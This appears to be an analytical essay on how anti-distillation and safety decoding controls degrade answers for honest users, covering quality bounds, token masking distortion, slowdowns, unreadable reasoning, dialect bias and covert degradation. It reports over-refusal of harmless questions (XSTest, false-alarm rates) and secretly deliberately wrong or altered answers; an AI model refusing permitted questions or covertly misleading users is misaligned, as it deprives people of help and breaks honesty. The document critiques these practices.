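These controls give honest users slower answers, reasoning that is harder to follow, needless refusals and sometimes wrong answers. A provider can limit the average loss of quality by keeping the released distribution close to the original. But a limit on the average doesn't guarantee quality for any particular user, and it stops being useful as answers get longer.

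### What a small change guarantees

Suppose every answer has a quality score between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). With P for the original distribution over whole answers and Q for the released one, the average quality can change by at most

√(KL(Q‖P) / 2)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the share of probability that the control can move between answers to the square root of half the KL divergence. The average score falls most when that share moves from perfect answers, scored 1, to useless ones, scored 0, and it then falls by exactly that share. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the share is at most √0.01, or 0.1, so an average of 0.80 can't fall below 0.70.

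The real change in average quality is often much smaller. For example, a mask with a divergence of 0.02 nats removes about 2% of the probability, so it can change average quality by at most 0.02.

The divergence in the formula is the total over all tokens in the answer. If a 500-token answer changes by 0.02 nats at each token, the total is 10 nats, and the formula limits the change in quality to 2.2. Quality can't change by more than 1, so the formula isn't useful once the total reaches 2 nats. To keep the limit at 0.1 over 500 tokens, the provider could change each token by only 0.00004 nats on average.

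An average drop of 0.1 could mean that every answer gets slightly worse, or that one in ten goes from perfect to useless. Rare errors can also become much more common. If the original model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 answer out of 1,000, the released model could make it in about 12 out of 1,000 at a divergence of 0.02 nats.

Averaging over prompts can hide even larger losses. Allouah and colleagues apply their budget to the average prompt, so a provider could leave the answers to 99% of prompts unchanged and use 2 nats on each of the others without exceeding an average of 0.02 nats. Two nats is enough to mask answers that make up 86% of the probability. If those were the good answers and the rest were useless, users sending those prompts would get nothing of value, while the average share of good answers across all prompts would fall by less than 0.01.

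### Why controlling one token at a time distorts text

Suppose a provider bans the word "hell", and a model is equally likely to start a reply with "What the" or "Oh". It continues with "hell" 90% of the time after "What the" and 10% of the time after "Oh". Of all replies, 45% start with "Oh" and continue without "hell", and 5% start with "What the" and continue without it. If the provider could keep only the whole replies without "hell", 10% of them would start with "What the".

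Masking "hell" at each step doesn't affect the opening, so half the replies still start with "What the". The model then has to continue with words it would rarely have chosen there, which is likely to sound awkward. Both methods remove the banned word completely, but masking moves the distribution over whole replies by 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for choosing among whole replies.

Rejection sampling corrects the distortion by generating complete drafts with the unaltered model and discarding any that contain the banned word. Here half the drafts survive, so each reply takes two drafts on average. If 99.9% of the model's drafts contained something forbidden, each reply would take 1,000 on average. The user also can't see the first word until a complete draft has passed the check.

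Another correction, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several masked drafts in parallel and gives each a weight. At every step, it multiplies a draft's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place, which is 0.1 after "What the" and 0.9 after "Oh". It then picks a draft at random in proportion to the weights. In longer texts, it repeats this selection, dropping low-weight drafts and copying high-weight ones. With two drafts, the share of replies that start with "What the" falls from 50% to 30%, and with ten it falls to 12%. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of drafts.

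A provider can avoid the extra drafts by predicting how each opening will turn out. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to estimate from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have a desired property. If the classifier correctly estimated a 10% chance of a clean reply after "What the" and 90% after "Oh", multiplying the openings' probabilities by these numbers and rescaling would give the right proportions. The distortion returns wherever the classifier is wrong. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a related method for forcing output into a fixed grammar, which developers often need when a program has to read the answer. Their method learns its estimates from its own earlier drafts, so it improves only with repeated sampling from the same prompt.

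The defences Allouah and colleagues tested also work token by token, so this distortion may cause some of their teacher models' loss of accuracy.

### How much slower the answers are

In tests by Allouah and colleagues, antidistillation sampling took 2.93 times as long as ordinary generation on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and 3.85 times as long on the harder MATH problems. The product of experts, which runs the proxy once per token instead of twice, took 1.64 times as long on GSM8K and 2.33 times as long on MATH.

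Dao and colleagues also compared the speed of antidistillation sampling with that of their own defence, which uses a proxy only during training. They ran each method on one H100 graphics processor, generating 64 answers at a time.

| Method | Seconds per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered teacher | 25.8 | 828.5 | 20.1 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 89.2 | 465.1 | 39.3 |
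| Dao and colleagues' defence | 31.5 | 708.3 | 20.2 |

Antidistillation sampling took about 3.5 times as long per batch but only 1.8 times as long per token, which implies that the altered answers were almost twice as long as the originals. Customers who pay by the token would therefore pay almost twice as much, even if the provider absorbed the cost of the proxy model.

The slowdown would probably be smaller for a frontier model. Allouah and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter proxy for a 7-billion-parameter teacher, whereas a provider could use the same proxy with a much larger teacher. Anchored Decoding, which uses a much smaller second model, took only slightly longer than ordinary generation. But a small proxy may be worse at predicting a large student's behaviour.

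### Whether people can follow the reasoning

A person may read a model's reasoning to check the answer or to learn how to solve the problem. Accuracy scores don't measure whether the reasoning is still useful for this, because a teacher model can write nonsense and still give the right answer. Dao and colleagues saw antidistillation sampling produce correct answers after reasoning that contained meaningless tokens or switched languages partway through. In an example from Allouah and colleagues about seats on an aeroplane, the teacher repeated the word "raid", brought in "Raiders" and copied out the question.

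Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify each step, see its relevance and check it. They told it to ignore length and style. The product of experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both sets of problems, and stayed much closer to the unaltered teacher. A person also rated 30 of the traces without knowing which method had produced each one. Claude's ratings differed from the person's by an average of 0.4 points, which is good agreement, though the sample is small.

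Fluent text can still contain bad reasoning. GPT-4o mini rated traces from Dao and colleagues' defence as more fluent than those from antidistillation sampling. But when the researchers checked 100 GSM8K traces without knowing which defence had produced each one, they found strictly valid reasoning in 36 of 50 from their own defence and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling. This difference could easily be due to chance.

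*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher finish its answer before changing anything. A small model reduces the reasoning to a skeleton of its main steps, a program merges some of those steps, and the teacher rewrites the result as prose. The method copies the final answer unchanged, so the teacher loses no accuracy. A language model judged the rewritten reasoning at most 6.2% less natural than the original. Antidistillation sampling reduced naturalness by 27% to 47%, but this was at a strong setting, which also lowered the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 91% to 72%.

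Those naturalness scores probably overstate how useful the edited traces are. Li and colleagues tell the teacher to leave out intermediate details and write in a dense, formal and less transparent style. They reverse cognitive load theory's advice on presenting teaching material in order to confuse student models. That theory is about human students, so the edited reasoning should be hard for people to learn from too. The editing also roughly doubles the processing time.

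Rewriting a model's reasoning traces can amount to deleting most of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues' rewriting reduced students' accuracy far more than other defences did, and they published the rewritten GSM8K traces from their best instructions. Allouah and colleagues compared 5,231 of these with the originals and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. Almost 72% of the rewritten traces had at most five words, so in most cases a reader would get little more than the answer. The students' low scores probably have more to do with missing reasoning than with reasoning that is hard to learn from.

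Mild rewriting can also do damage, especially to code. In Jiang's tests, paraphrasing lowered the teacher's own score on Python problems by 9% to 12%, because the paraphrasing model renamed variables and broke the handling of unusual cases. The same paraphrasing barely affected the student trained on the output, so honest programmers would have received worse code in exchange for almost no protection.

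### Needless refusals

Some harmless questions look dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 of them. Llama 2, with its default instructions, refused 38% outright. These refusals came from its training and instructions, without any special decoding rule, but a rule that makes refusals more likely can add to them.

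General tests can miss refusals of honest users' questions. SafeDecoding lowered helpfulness scores only slightly on MT-Bench, but that test has just 80 questions, spread over categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Few of them concern drug doses, computer security or an abusive partner, so a model could refuse many more questions on these topics and keep nearly the same score.

Even a low rate of false alarms produces many needless refusals when harmful requests are rare. TrajGuard, the method that monitors a model's internal states, stopped 95% of attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests. At those rates, if 100 out of 100,000 requests were harmful, a provider would block 95 harmful requests and up to about 1,500 harmless ones, so as many as 94% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

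### Dialects and minority groups

Controls on toxic language can work worse for some groups of people than for others. A classifier learns what counts as toxic from examples that people have labelled. If a dialect appears more often in the examples labelled toxic, the classifier may treat its ordinary words as signs of toxicity. Suppose it estimates that a harmless dialect word is three times as likely in toxic text as in other text, and the decoding rule reduces the word's odds to a third. An inoffensive sentence with five such words then becomes about 243 times less likely.

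In a 2021 study, Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested several ways of detoxifying a language model, including GeDi, on text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Detoxification made the model worse at predicting harmless text in general, and disproportionately worse for these two kinds. The researchers traced this disparity to accidental associations in the data used to define toxicity. A person who wrote in African American English would therefore get poorer continuations.

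Welbl and colleagues similarly found the same year that basic detoxification methods greatly reduced automatic toxicity scores but made the model worse at covering texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as toxic. Reducing the score further at that point may remove more harmless language than abuse.

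Both studies used models that are now old, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. But newer methods can still depend on automatic scores. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* describes a 2026 method that changes the numerical representation of the prompt and leaves decoding unchanged. It stops as soon as the answer's automatic toxicity score falls below 0.5, to avoid changing the text more than necessary. In earlier research, that threshold agreed with human raters 88% of the time. If the other 12% of cases are concentrated in one dialect, its speakers will be the most affected.

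Newer controls often use a language model as the judge, but the judge may still be biased against some dialects. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback didn't remove this prejudice. The study didn't test decoding controls, but its results are a reason to measure false alarms separately for each dialect before using a language model as a judge.

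### Degrading answers without telling the user

A provider that suspects misuse can openly refuse to answer or secretly give worse answers. The American security agencies recommend the latter for suspected distillers. Researchers disagree about whether altered reasoning is good for honest users.

Providers now hide most of their models' reasoning. In a 2026 post titled "Antidistillation preserves AI openness, originality, and safety", Trockman and Savani argue for the control on the grounds that providers could show the reasoning to everyone again if altering it made it useless to rivals. In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues list the hiding of reasoning as a harm caused by distillation, and illustrate it with a solution that the provider has redacted or summarised. They also list preserving the teacher's performance as a requirement, so in their view a method that ruins the answers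 has failed.

Zico Kolter, who developed the method with Savani and colleagues, also gave a safety argument for it in a talk. He said there was value in closed models staying ahead of open ones for at least a period, so that people can understand their capabilities, and he did not want every new closed model to be easy to clone. Everyone would share that safety benefit, including people who never use the service, but it exists only if the defence works against attackers who adapt.

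Critics reply that showing damaged reasoning is a poor kind of openness. Hartman, Savani and colleagues object that antidistillation sampling often makes traces ungrammatical and that DOGe makes them very difficult to follow. One of their DOGe examples contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line". They don't consider summaries a safe alternative either, because a summary can add claims missing from the original reasoning and leave out important steps. Dao and colleagues, who propose their own defence, also warn against reducing readability or users' trust.

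Alterations that read smoothly are more dangerous than obvious nonsense for someone who relies on a model's reasoning to check an answer, because they are harder to notice. Hartman and colleagues' own method, TraceGuard, can remove a correction from the reasoning trace and leave the mistake. The reader may then believe the trace is complete, whereas they would know that a summary leaves something out.

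Secretly wrong answers are worse still. In Jiang's tests, they lowered the teacher's mathematics score roughly in proportion to the share of answers that were wrong, but hardly affected the student's performance in mathematics or programming. If 5% of answers are deliberately wrong, someone who asks 20 questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one deliberately wrong answer. Asking again helps only people who can recognise a wrong answer. This limit also applies to the matched-utility budget for retries.

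Changing the outputs only for suspected distillers spares most customers but harms honest ones who are wrongly flagged. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. Honest customers can complain or go elsewhere if the provider blocks them openly, but if it secretly degrades their answers, they may blame themselves or act on bad advice, and the provider won't get the complaints that would reveal its mistake.

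Legitimate researchers may be among the users most likely to look suspicious, because they too send many systematic questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that careless talk of "distillation attacks" could lead people to associate a common research method with crime. A detector that looks only at the pattern of requests could likewise mistake legitimate research for misuse.

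Secrecy helps the provider because a distiller who is openly refused learns at once that the provider has caught the account, and can switch to another. If the provider hides the changes, the distiller may waste money on bad training data. This benefit is limited because attackers can routinely clean their data.

A provider could keep part of the advantage without deceiving anyone about the facts they rely on. It could leave final answers unchanged, label reasoning as edited or summarised, and state in its terms that it may alter the reasoning it shows to suspected distillers. It could also let flagged customers appeal. Distillers would learn that a defence exists, but careful ones would probably assume that already.
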